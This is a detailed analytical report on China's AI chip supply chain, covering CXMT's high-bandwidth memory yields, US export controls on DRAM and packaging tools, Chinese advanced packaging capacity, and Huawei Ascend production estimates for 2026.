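- At the end of August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* said it had begun making the memory in small quantities.
- Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* used the industry's term for early batches from an unproven process, and thought that mass production was possible in 2027.
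- In late October, Reuters' sources said that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months.
- In early December, EconoTimes said that limited production was under way.

The difference may only be one of wording, because samples have to come off a production line and the same batch could be called a test or small-scale production. None of these reports describes volume production, and Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, states that no Chinese manufacturer had reached it by late November. According to The Investor, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the designer Cambricon were testing the memory, and CXMT planned to expand output in 2027, but none of the three companies had confirmed this publicly.

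Earlier announcements are a reason for caution. In 2024 Tom's Hardware ran the headline *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. HBM2 is a much older type, and if Downing is right, CXMT never supplied much of it.

According to the Reuters report, only about 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E meets specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. If both figures refer to 12-die stacks and all the losses happen during stacking, SK Hynix stacks about 97% of layers successfully and CXMT between 87% and 90%. To catch up, CXMT would have to raise its success rate per layer by only seven to ten percentage points, which may be hard. Until then, it would use 40 to 60 dies for every working stack, while SK Hynix uses about 17.

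As a rough estimate, suppose CXMT set aside 10,000 of the roughly 300,000 wafers it can process each month for HBM3E, with dies of 110 square millimetres. Each wafer would hold about 580 dies, enough in total for 480,000 stacks of 12 a month. At a yield of 25%, 120,000 of those would work, or about 1.4 million a year. With SK Hynix's yield, the same wafers would give about four million a year. Huawei's stockpile, if SemiAnalysis is right about its size, was equal to nine years of CXMT's production at the 25% yield.

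CXMT could make up for poor yields by using more wafers, but it would then make less ordinary memory, which it can easily sell in a worldwide shortage. A company that cared only about profit would probably wait. Reuters' sources say CXMT is going ahead because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory to increase their output, and the government is backing the effort to replace Nvidia.

Stacking may also limit output. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warned that even with suitable dies, CXMT could be held back by slow assembly, bonding and warping, because the process is new to it. The same outlet had earlier argued that assembling a stack is easier than making the most advanced DRAM. Both can be true, because a company can lose most of its output while learning even the easier process.

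The quality of CXMT's memory is a smaller worry than the quantity. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E, but five stacks at HBM3's 819 GB/s would still provide the 4,000 GB/s that Huawei wants. The test result also makes CXMT's progress look less sudden. According to DIGITIMES, the company planned in 2025 to start mass-producing HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027, so if its new product performs like HBM3, it is roughly on schedule at best.

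Reuters places CXMT at least one generation behind in commercial production, since Samsung was already selling HBM4. In a news article on the website of the Office of Senator Banks (2026), Rolf Bulk of the research firm Futurum put CXMT's technology two to three generations behind the leaders. Judged by tested performance rather than product name, CXMT's HBM seems about two generations behind.

### How US rules apply to CXMT

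American rules restrict CXMT's access to chipmaking tools as well as its rivals' exports to China. In 2022 BIS set an 18-nanometre threshold for DRAM, but it later found that manufacturers could fit in much more memory without crossing it, by using more compact cells or by stacking. In December 2024 it therefore switched to other criteria, including a memory density limit of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

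TechInsights measured a 16-gigabit CXMT die at about 67 square millimetres, a density of 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre, which was well below the new limit. In January 2025 BIS lowered the limit to 0.20 and, Cleary explains, also began to classify as advanced any DRAM with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die, a test aimed at HBM. A Chinese factory making such dies now counts as advanced, and American suppliers need a licence for almost anything they sell it.

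BIS also restricted the specialised machines used for stacking. Its list includes tools that etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than seven micrometres a minute, and tools that expose the vias after grinding. Chinese toolmakers are fairly strong in etching, so this control will probably delay CXMT and reduce its yield somewhat, but is unlikely to stop it altogether.

The Pentagon has designated CXMT a Chinese military company. This designation is separate from BIS's Entity List and does not forbid American firms to supply CXMT. It mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and makes other customers nervous. CXMT has sued to overturn it while trying to use the memory shortage to expand abroad, according to *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* (Wang, 2026). Winning the suit would help CXMT sell ordinary memory to foreign computer makers but would not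 get it any restricted machines. The MATCH Act is a bigger threat to its HBM than the designation. *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) reports that Beijing has also drafted a rule requiring approval for exports of some Chinese memory technology.

### Where does Huawei's own memory come from?

Huawei is now shipping HBM under its own name without saying who makes it, according to Downing. Huawei could have designed the stack and bought the DRAM dies from a Chinese factory that wants to avoid the attention of American regulators. It could also be using imported dies from its stockpile or from unofficial sellers.

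A Chinese source is more plausible for the slower of the two memories Huawei announced. Four stacks with the speed of HBM2E, which the leading companies introduced around 2020, would be enough to reach its 1,600 GB/s. The 4,000 GB/s version is harder to explain if no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. TechInsights may eventually identify the source by taking a product apart, as it did for the processor dies.

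Huawei does not seem to be getting enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In November 2026 it was reportedly telling some customers to find their own HBM for the AI chips they wanted to buy, according to Stan.

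## Why does advanced packaging matter, and how far is it controlled?

A Chinese company with processor dies from SMIC and a stock of memory still needs advanced packaging to join them into one unit. Advanced packaging also lets a manufacturer build a large accelerator from several small dies, which are easier to make than a single large die. Chinese firms already do this kind of packaging in volume. US rules make it hard for them to package dies made abroad and to buy some machines, but do little to stop them packaging dies made in China.

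### From separate parts to one accelerator

An ordinary package protects a die and connects it to a circuit board. High-bandwidth memory needs far more connections than a circuit board can provide, so the packager puts the processor and memory on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that usually contains only wiring. The usual order is:

1. A factory etches holes part of the way through a silicon wafer, fills them with copper and adds fine wiring on top. This wafer will become the interposers.
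2. The packager forms tiny metal bumps on the processor dies, tests them and cuts them apart.
3. It places the dies and finished memory stacks side by side on the interposer wafer, heats the bumps to join them, and fills the gaps with resin.
4. It grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper shows, adds larger bumps there, and cuts out the assemblies.
5. It mounts each assembly on a substrate, a small laminated board whose wiring spreads the connections out far enough for an ordinary circuit board. Then it adds a lid for cooling and tests the product.

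SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company in the Chinese city of Jiangyin, can place the bumps under a die 20 micrometres apart, but those under the whole assembly are at least 130 micrometres apart, according to its half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026). That is about 2,500 connections per square millimetre above the interposer, compared with about 59 below it.

By the third step the packager is handling expensive parts, and once the resin sets it usually can't replace a bad one. Suppose it starts assembling 10,000 accelerators, each with two processor dies and eight memory stacks. It tests everything beforehand, but 2% of the dies and 1% of the stacks still turn out to be faulty or badly attached, and 3% of assemblies fail for other reasons, such as warping. The share that works is 0.98² × 0.99⁸ × 0.97, or 86%. The packager throws away about 1,400 accelerators containing 11,200 memory stacks,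 although only 800 of those stacks were faulty or badly attached. At the $4,000 per stack that a Shenzhen broker quoted in 2026, the discarded memory alone would be worth about $45 million.

A less experienced packager wastes much more. The next table gives all ten parts the same chance of success and ignores other failures.

| Success rate per part | Accelerators that work | Stacks used per working accelerator |
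|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 95% | 8.4 |
| 99% | 90% | 8.8 |
| 97% | 74% | 10.8 |
| 95% | 60% | 13.4 |

SJ Semiconductor does not report its yields, so outsiders cannot tell which row best fits China's packagers. Yield matters more in China than in Taiwan because Chinese companies cannot easily replace the memory they waste.

### Building one large chip from small ones

Chiplets are the small dies in a multi-die processor. They appeal to China mainly because a defect ruins a small die instead of a large one. The simple yield formula and illustrative defect rates used earlier to explain SMIC's difficulties show how much this helps. Each accelerator below has 800 square millimetres of processor silicon.

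| Defects per cm² | Design | Dies per wafer | Working dies | Accelerators per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | One 800 mm² die | 64 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | Four 200 mm² dies | 306 | 168 | 42 |
| 0.1 | One 800 mm² die | 64 | 29 | 29 |
| 0.1 | Four 200 mm² dies | 306 | 250 | 62 |

The weaker factory gets seven times as many accelerators from a wafer by splitting the design into four small dies. That is also more than the better factory gets from single large dies. The gain depends on testing the small dies before assembly. If the packager combined four untested dies, only 9% of the sets would work, the same share as for the large die. Real gains are smaller, because designers of large dies build in spare circuits and packaging more parts causes more failures.

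The dies also have to exchange data that would otherwise stay on one piece of silicon. The two dies in Nvidia's B200 can exchange 10,000 GB/s. At 0.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, a typical figure for neighbouring dies on shared silicon, that takes 40 watts. Between separate packages, a typical figure is nearer 5 picojoules, so the same traffic would take 400 watts. Data from another die also arrives later, so engineers have to arrange the work to limit how much data crosses between dies.

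Packaging cannot make up for older transistors so easily. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes at 7 nanometres, has a performance density of 6.0. To match the B200's TPP of 36,000 at that density, a designer would need 6,000 square millimetres of processor silicon, more than seven dies of the A100's size, before adding any memory. Better circuit design accounts for some of the B200's lead, so a newer 7-nanometre design would need less silicon. But the package would still be enormous, and it would take correspondingly more wafer area to make and more electricity to run.

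Chiplets are also why BIS counts performance across the whole package. A die with a TPP of 1,500 is below every limit for AI accelerators. Four of them in one package have a combined TPP of 6,000, which is above the 4,800 threshold, but the product would escape the controls if BIS judged each die separately. The transistor limit for foundries covers the whole package for the same reason.

### Four kinds of control

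| Control | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| On the finished product | Sales of accelerators above the performance limits | Production inside China |
| On equipment | Advanced machines for vertical connections, throughout China | Older machines, and most bonding machines for unlisted buyers |
| On listed companies | Supplies subject to US rules | Supplies outside US jurisdiction, and packagers not on the list |
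| On packagers as checkpoints | Dies from foreign foundries that no approved packager has vouched for | Dies made by SMIC |

CSIS says the December 2024 equipment control covers machines that BIS considers more useful for advanced memory, while BIS tried to keep older through-silicon via equipment available. The holes in an interposer are typically about 10 micrometres wide and 100 deep. Their depth-to-width ratio of ten is at the limit BIS set for etching machines, but the control applies only to machines that cut faster than seven micrometres a minute. A packager could still make interposers with slower machines, but each wafer would take at least 14 minutes, so it would need more machines.

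BIS controls bonding, which joins dies to one another or to an interposer, more lightly. An older entry on the control list covers many die-bonding machines, but a seller ordinarily needs a licence for China only if the buyer or the intended use is restricted. The rules are much tighter for a few companies. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* counts sixteen that face a wider cut-off from foreign-made equipment, including XMC, a subsidiary of the memory maker YMTC that is developing high-bandwidth memory.

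The foundry due diligence rule uses packaging as a checkpoint. BIS has approved no Chinese packagers under the rule, and even an approved packager can no longer clear a Chinese company's die.

### What Chinese packagers can do

SJ Semiconductor is the best-documented case. SMIC and JCET, China's largest packaging company, founded it in 2014, and BIS added it to the Entity List in December 2020. SMIC sold its stake the next year for about $400 million. Many observers saw the sale as an attempt to protect SJ Semiconductor from US restrictions, but it remains listed. The company has still grown quickly. As Chinese designers looked for an alternative to TSMC's CoWoS, packages that combine several chiplets rose from 5.3% of its revenue in 2022 to over 56% by mid-2025, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026).

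By June 2026 the company's main technologies had reached different stages:

- It was mass-producing packages with silicon interposers, and stacks of dies joined by small bumps.
- It was making small trial batches with interposers built from layers of insulating film and metal instead of silicon.
- It had validated, but was not yet mass-producing, silicon bridges (small pieces of silicon that connect neighbouring dies without a full interposer) and hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without solder.

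SJ Semiconductor's largest silicon interposer is about 2,570 square millimetres, roughly three times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Two dies the size of Huawei's Ascend die and eight memory stacks take up about 2,210 square millimetres, so they would just fit. The company claims that its silicon-interposer packaging is of the same generation as the world leaders'. That is believable for silicon interposers, but TSMC has been joining Nvidia's Blackwell dies with silicon bridges since 2024. SJ Semiconductor did not finish developing a bridge process for packages twice the size of its largest interposer until the first half of 2026.

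JCET said in 2023 that it had begun mass-producing multi-die packages. It now plans to spend 7.8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) on a plant in Shanghai for AI processors, dense memory and car electronics, according to *Chinese chip packaging giant JCET plans US$1.1b AI chip packaging plant* (Li, 2026). SJ Semiconductor started building two plants in May and June, at a planned cost of nearly 20 billion yuan. These announcements show that the companies have ambition and money, but not how much they can produce. *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026) reports that smaller specialists and start-ups are also entering the business.

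In 2016 AMD sold Tongfu, another large Chinese packaging company, 85% of two packaging plants, in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, for about $371 million. The deal included a permanent, royalty-free licence to use AMD's packaging technology there for any customer. Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that export rules written years later cannot undo the deal. Tongfu named Huawei's chip design arm as an important customer in a filing at the time, but Wilcox found no public record that Tongfu had used AMD's technology for anyone except AMD. The licence also covers the older work of mounting dies on substrates, which would help a company learn to package AI chips, but TSMC, not Tongfu, did the advanced packaging for AMD's MI300X accelerator.

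As of April 2026, BIS had not put Tongfu on the Entity List, though it still could. A listing would also hurt AMD, which bought $1.5 billion of services from their joint venture in the first nine months of 2025. Wilcox thinks no other supplier could take on that volume.

### Which tools and materials still come from abroad?

In 2024 American companies made 65% of worldwide sales of the wafer-processing tools used in advanced packaging, Japanese companies 15% and Chinese companies 7%, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. China's share had risen by four percentage points since 2019, mostly because of etching and deposition tools from NAURA and AMEC. These figures exclude bonding machines, where China lost share. They may also understate how much Chinese packagers buy from domestic toolmakers, because they cover worldwide sales and Chinese toolmakers sell mainly in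 China.

Japanese machines are especially important for grinding, cutting and testing. Sales to China by the three large Japanese makers of wafer-fabrication tools fell by almost 20% in the year to March 2026. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026) reports that over the same period, sales to China grew by nearly 10% at Disco, which makes grinding and cutting machines, and by about 20% at Advantest, which makes testers. Chinese factories were replacing foreign machines for making dies while buying more foreign machines for the later steps.

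Chinese companies are developing substitutes for foreign packaging equipment. NAURA is working on hybrid bonding machines and AMEC on machines that cut dies apart with plasma, though AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026) says much of the new equipment is in early validation. By June 2026, SJ Semiconductor was using Chinese grinding and cutting machines in trial production but was still validating some Chinese materials for the same steps.

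The company also reported a shortage of core materials for multi-die packages, without naming them. Likely candidates include the insulating film in the substrates, almost all of it supplied by Japan's Ajinomoto, and a special glass cloth that keeps substrates from warping, most of it supplied by Japan's Nittobo. Demand for AI chips has made such materials scarce for packagers everywhere, so the shortage alone does not show that the controls are working.

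### Is packaging a good place to apply controls?

A Chinese securities firm argued in a March 2026 report, cited by Wilcox, that advanced packaging and testing would limit China's supply of computing power. Li (2026) identifies the same bottleneck in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving*. If they are right, Washington could reduce China's output of AI chips by cutting off packaging tools and materials, no matter how many dies SMIC makes.

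SJ Semiconductor's accounts suggest that packaging capacity was not the main bottleneck. Its revenue from multi-die packages grew by only 2.6% in the first half of 2026, despite the AI boom and the equipment it had added. Its costs rose faster than its sales, partly because of depreciation on the new capacity, and it warned investors that it might not find enough work for its next plants. If packaging lines had been the scarcest part of the supply chain, the company would probably have done better. It seems more likely that it was short of dies, memory or substrate materials. This is better evidence than a broker's forecast, but it covers only one company in one half-year, and new machines take time to reach full output.

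Packaging tools are also hard to control separately from other chipmaking tools. Bumps 20 micrometres apart are about 500 times as widely spaced as the finest wires on a 7-nanometre chip, so packagers can print them with old lithography machines that thousands of factories use. A ban broad enough to stop Chinese packaging would therefore also hurt makers of phone and car chips in China, and the American and Japanese companies that supply them. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch) argues that controls have already pushed China towards packaging as a way around its weakness in making dies. Two toolmakers that would lose sales under tighter rules, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the paper, but its description of China's strategy is right. SJ Semiconductor itself calls multi-die packaging the most practical way to build powerful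 chips with China's own processes.

Hybrid bonding is the most promising target for a narrower control. Few companies make the machines, the leading one is Besi of the Netherlands, and future memory stacks and three-dimensional processors will increasingly depend on them. Chinese engineers have already had some practice with the technique. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* cites the Jasminer X4, a Chinese cryptocurrency-mining chip that used hybrid bonding to stack processor circuits on memory, though a mining chip is much easier to make than an AI accelerator. A control on hybrid bonding machines would have to come before NAURA's versions work well, and either the Dutch government would have to agree to it or Washington would have to impose it.

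## How many AI chips can Huawei and its Chinese rivals produce?

According to the research group Epoch AI (2026), Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, with the combined computing power of roughly 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship that year. China's other chip designers probably add about a quarter of Huawei's total. Memory is the main limit on output, and Huawei has responded by using slower memory in half of its new chips. It also joins hundreds or thousands of processors into single systems, which makes up for some of their weakness but uses more electricity and leaves more parts that can fail.

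### Why the newest Ascends have smaller dies

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019 and followed it with the 910B, which has one large processor die, and the 910C, which has two. In 2026 it introduced the 950PR and 950DT, which use the same pair of smaller dies but different memory.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 300 to 400, depending on version | 64 | about 1,600 |
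| Ascend 910C | about 780 | 128 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 490 | 128 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 550 | 144 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 | 80 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | about 2,250 | 288 | 8,000 |

The 950s are slower than the 910C at 16-bit arithmetic because they contain much less silicon, with two dies of about 400 square millimetres instead of two of about 665. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, but the 950 depends on SMIC, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get more working ones from each wafer. A simple yield formula supports this. The 40% yield reported by the Financial Times implies 0.14 defects per square centimetre, and at that rate a wafer gives about 16 working pairs of the large dies or 41 of the small ones. The small dies therefore provide about 1.8 times as much computing power per wafer, even though each pair is slower.

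The 950s can also do 4-bit arithmetic, which many companies now use to run models, at 2,000 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's B300 does 13,500 trillion, almost seven times as many, and the company's next generation, Rubin, does about 35,000 trillion. The gap between the 950s and the B300 is smaller per dollar. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar but has the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A company that uses its chips mainly to generate text might care more about the bandwidth.

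The 950PR is for recommendation systems and processing prompts, which depend less on memory bandwidth. Xu (2025) called its memory a low-cost form of HBM in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech that set out Huawei's plans. Epoch AI doubts this because a picture said to be of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor dies for HBM, and the bandwidth is closer to that of LPDDR, the memory used in phones and laptops. CXMT makes plenty of LPDDR, so using it would explain how Huawei could produce the 950PR in volume before any Chinese company could supply much HBM.

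Huawei's next chip, the 960, should double the 950's computing speed. Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the training version will arrive in early 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. It will only roughly match Nvidia's H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, about five years after the H100 began shipping.

### Joining hundreds of chips into one system

Huawei is most competitive in large systems, which it calls SuperPoDs. The first, also known as CloudMatrix 384, connects 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, using copper cables inside each rack and optical links between them. The chips together perform about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system performs about 180,000 trillion, so Huawei's system is faster, but only because it uses five times as many chips.

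The CloudMatrix draws an estimated 560 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for Nvidia's system. It uses 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computation. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $340,000 a year, roughly $200,000 more than for Nvidia machines of equal speed. The extra cost is small compared with the system's reported price of $8.2 million. The extra power matters more where operators are struggling to get a grid connection, which is a bigger problem in the United States than in China.

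Long distances between racks also require optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back and fail more often than copper cables. A system of 4,096 processors would ordinarily need 48,000 of them, according to Huawei (2026). If each lasted a million hours on average, one would fail about every 21 hours. Huawei's newest system, the Atlas 960E, replaces the modules with 5,500 larger optical units placed close to the processors. The company says this saves more than 550 kilowatts, doubles the time between faults and keeps the system available 99.8% of the time. Customers have not yet tested those figures because the 960 chips don't go on sale until 2027.

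The hardest problem is moving data between so many chips. Any chip in Nvidia's 72-chip system can exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all are transmitting. The CloudMatrix can do this too, but at less than half the speed per chip. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot maintain such connections across thousands of chips, so the larger SuperPoDs have several layers: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and further switches between groups. Data going to a distant chip passes through shared links that can become congested, so engineers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

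The systems have also turned out smaller than Huawei announced. In 2025 Xu promised up to 8,192 chips in a 950 SuperPoD and 15,488 in a 960 SuperPoD. A year later the maximum was rising from 1,024 to 4,096 chips, according to Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026). The 4,096-chip Atlas 960E has the same total speed as the 950 system that Huawei had promised for the end of 2026. By this measure Huawei is slightly late, although some analysts saw the launch as evidence of unusually fast progress.

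More than 1,000 of Huawei's 910C systems were in use by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), up from just over 300 a year earlier. If each has the full 384 chips, that is about 384,000 processors.

### Moving from CUDA to CANN

CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. A programmer who moves a model to Ascend may have to rewrite the routines that do the heaviest arithmetic, then work out why the model runs slowly or gives slightly different results. Good software makes a large difference to speed even on identical hardware. In one test cited by Epoch AI, an Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

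Huawei is trying to make the move easier. Xu promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025, and the 950 can run code written in a style closer to CUDA's. Chinese AI companies are helping, partly because they cannot count on getting Nvidia chips. DeepSeek has released Ascend versions of some of its software libraries, which let developers use the same Python commands on Huawei and Nvidia chips, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. Volunteers also maintain an Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models. It supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to Tao (2026) in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*.

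Huawei counted 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Nvidia claims millions, but it counts everyone who has registered. A few hundred engineers at DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance probably matter more than either total, because thousands of other companies can use their models and tools without writing low-level code.

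### Huawei's rivals and the state's money

Cambricon, founded in 2016 by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is Huawei's best-known independent Chinese rival. BIS put it on the Entity List in 2022. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (SemiAnalysis, 2025) that its chips are popular with ByteDance. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon hoped to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026 but that only about 20% of its best dies worked.

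Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlun design chips mainly for their parent companies' data centres, which gives them a guaranteed first customer and engineers who can adapt the software to the chip. Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX make GPUs for outside buyers. Other companies have copied Huawei's approach to large systems. For example, the server maker Sugon showed a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in July 2026, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

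Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI computing power at about 80%. On that basis, Chinese companies together will produce the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026. Huawei's rivals compete with it for SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory, so Huawei may make fewer Ascends if Cambricon makes more chips.

The government pays for much of the expansion. The third round of its main chip fund, the Big Fund, began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). It invested $2 billion in CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues. They also report that SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei, raised $2.8 billion, and that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some local governments have offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. That would offset most of the extra electricity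 cost of running a CloudMatrix instead of Nvidia's machines.

### Which input limits output in 2026?

Huawei's output cannot exceed the smallest of its three supplies: processor dies, memory and packaging capacity.

**Processor dies.** Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would be able to process about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Suppose Huawei gets 10,000 of those wafers a month and uses them all for the 950. Each wafer holds about 143 dies, of which 57% work at 0.14 defects per square centimetre and 30% work at 0.3. Huawei would then get 5.2 to 9.8 million good dies a year, enough for 2.6 to 4.9 million processors at two dies each.

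**Memory.** Epoch AI matches each chip with the memory it can use, and measures computing power against the H100's:

| Memory | Chip | Processors | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Older foreign HBM, mostly from the 2024 stockpile | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Smuggled HBM | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
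| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nobody publishes China's total packaging capacity for AI chips, but Huawei's 2025 output gives a minimum. Patel and colleagues estimate that it included 653,000 910C chips. Their estimated output for 2026 would require 750,000 packages with HBM, only 15% more. Fears that SJ Semiconductor's packaging lines could sit idle suggest that packagers could handle the increase.

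Memory therefore limits production. Memory from all sources is enough for 1.5 million processors, and Chinese HBM alone is enough for only 240,000. The stockpile should run out by the end of 2026, after which Huawei will depend on CXMT, slower memory and whatever it can obtain illegally.

Two of the memory figures are weak. Epoch AI infers the amount of smuggled memory from jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result speculative. Its figure for Chinese HBM is probably too high for 2026, because CXMT was still only sending samples in late October. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's total would be about 1.26 million processors, equivalent to 760,000 H100s.

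The supply of dies is also tighter than it looks. Huxiu reports that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, has said China's advanced factories cannot meet demand for both phone and AI chips. If Huawei got only 5,000 wafers a month and 30% of dies worked, it could make 1.3 million processors, and dies would be about as scarce as memory. Smaller designers have less influence over SMIC and may well run out of wafers first. That would explain why 15 companies are competing for SMIC's capacity even though Huawei's main problem is memory.

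### Why published estimates differ

| Source | Year covered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS | 2025 | At most 200,000 Ascends |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 Ascends |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, using only CXMT's memory |
| Bloomberg, on Huawei's plans | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million dies, including those for 600,000 910Cs |
| IFP | 2026 | About 250,000 H100 equivalents, made in China |
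| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million Ascends, or 880,000 H100 equivalents |

Some of these figures count dies, while others count processors. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that gives a total in dies. Each 910C has two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 of these processors. Processor counts can also mislead, because some processors are more powerful than others. In Epoch AI's estimate, 910Cs are 29% of the units but provide 39% of the computing power.

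Foreign parts explain more of the gap. According to SemiAnalysis, the 2.9 million dies that TSMC made were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, so an estimate that leaves them out will be far too low for 2024 and 2025. Kessler gave Congress his figure in June 2025 without explaining how officials reached it, and he may have counted only what SMIC could make. Patel and colleagues thought the figure was far off even for SMIC alone, and expected SMIC to make more dies than Huawei had memory for.

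Assumptions about yield matter almost as much. If 20% of the 910C's large dies work, a wafer provides enough for eight processors, and if 40% work, it provides enough for 16. Making 200,000 910Cs a year would therefore take about 25,000 wafers at the lower yield or 12,500 at the higher. Even 25,000 is under 5% of the annual capacity that SemiAnalysis attributed to SMIC. Kessler's estimate therefore implies that SMIC had far less capacity than SemiAnalysis believed, or that Huawei got very little of it.

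IFP's figure follows from its calculation that a million H200s would equal four times what China could make in 2026. The figure is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone. Leaving out chips with foreign memory reduces Epoch's estimate to about 500,000 H100 equivalents, and leaving out the 950PR as well reduces it to 121,000. The remaining difference may therefore be due to how each group treated the 950PR.

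That chip also upset SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026. Patel and colleagues expected Ascend output to fall once the foreign HBM ran out, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei used slower memory anyway, and output seems to have nearly doubled, but half of the new processors have less than half the memory bandwidth of an H100.

Huawei publishes no production total. According to Huxiu, Eric Xu said in October 2026 that, by the company's own count, Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, but he gave no market share. He added that Ascend fell far short of domestic demand and urged suppliers to speed up production. The claim about Nvidia is plausible, given how few H200s Nvidia has delivered, but it is weak evidence of how much computing power China has. The 910C had sold out by August, and *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports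 that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200.

### Which models have Chinese companies trained on Chinese chips?

Training is harder to move to new hardware than running a finished model. A training run can last for weeks, and one faulty chip or link can stop all the processors involved. A company running a model can split its users among many small groups of chips and restart a group that fails.

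DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot trained mainly on Nvidia chips and would probably continue to. In September 2026, analysts still said that training in China often relied on American chips, according to AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026).

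There are real exceptions:

- Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascends in 2025. Its researchers reported using 30% of the chips' theoretical speed.
- iFlytek, a speech and AI company on the Entity List, says it trained its Spark X1 reasoning model entirely on Chinese hardware.
- Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, on Ascends from start to finish.

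Pangu is the most informative case because of its size. It shows that a company can train a very large model on Ascend chips if it has enough engineers who know the hardware well, as Huawei does. DeepSeek's failure suggests that in 2025 even a very capable customer still could not do this with Huawei's help.

Reports that a Chinese model "runs on Ascend" are much weaker evidence. Support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro in vLLM means a company can run the finished model on Huawei's chips, not that DeepSeek trained it on them. Being able to run it there still matters commercially, because a customer that runs its models on Ascends can keep its few Nvidia chips for training.

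### The US warning of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 BIS warned companies about using Ascend chips. Its first announcement said that using them anywhere in the world violated US export controls. BIS soon changed this to a warning about the risk of a violation, but the legal argument stayed the same:

1. Chips as fast as the Ascends fall under 3A090, and their makers almost certainly used American software or equipment. The foreign direct product rule therefore makes them subject to the EAR.
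2. Making them for Huawei, or sending them to it, would have needed a licence that BIS probably never gave.
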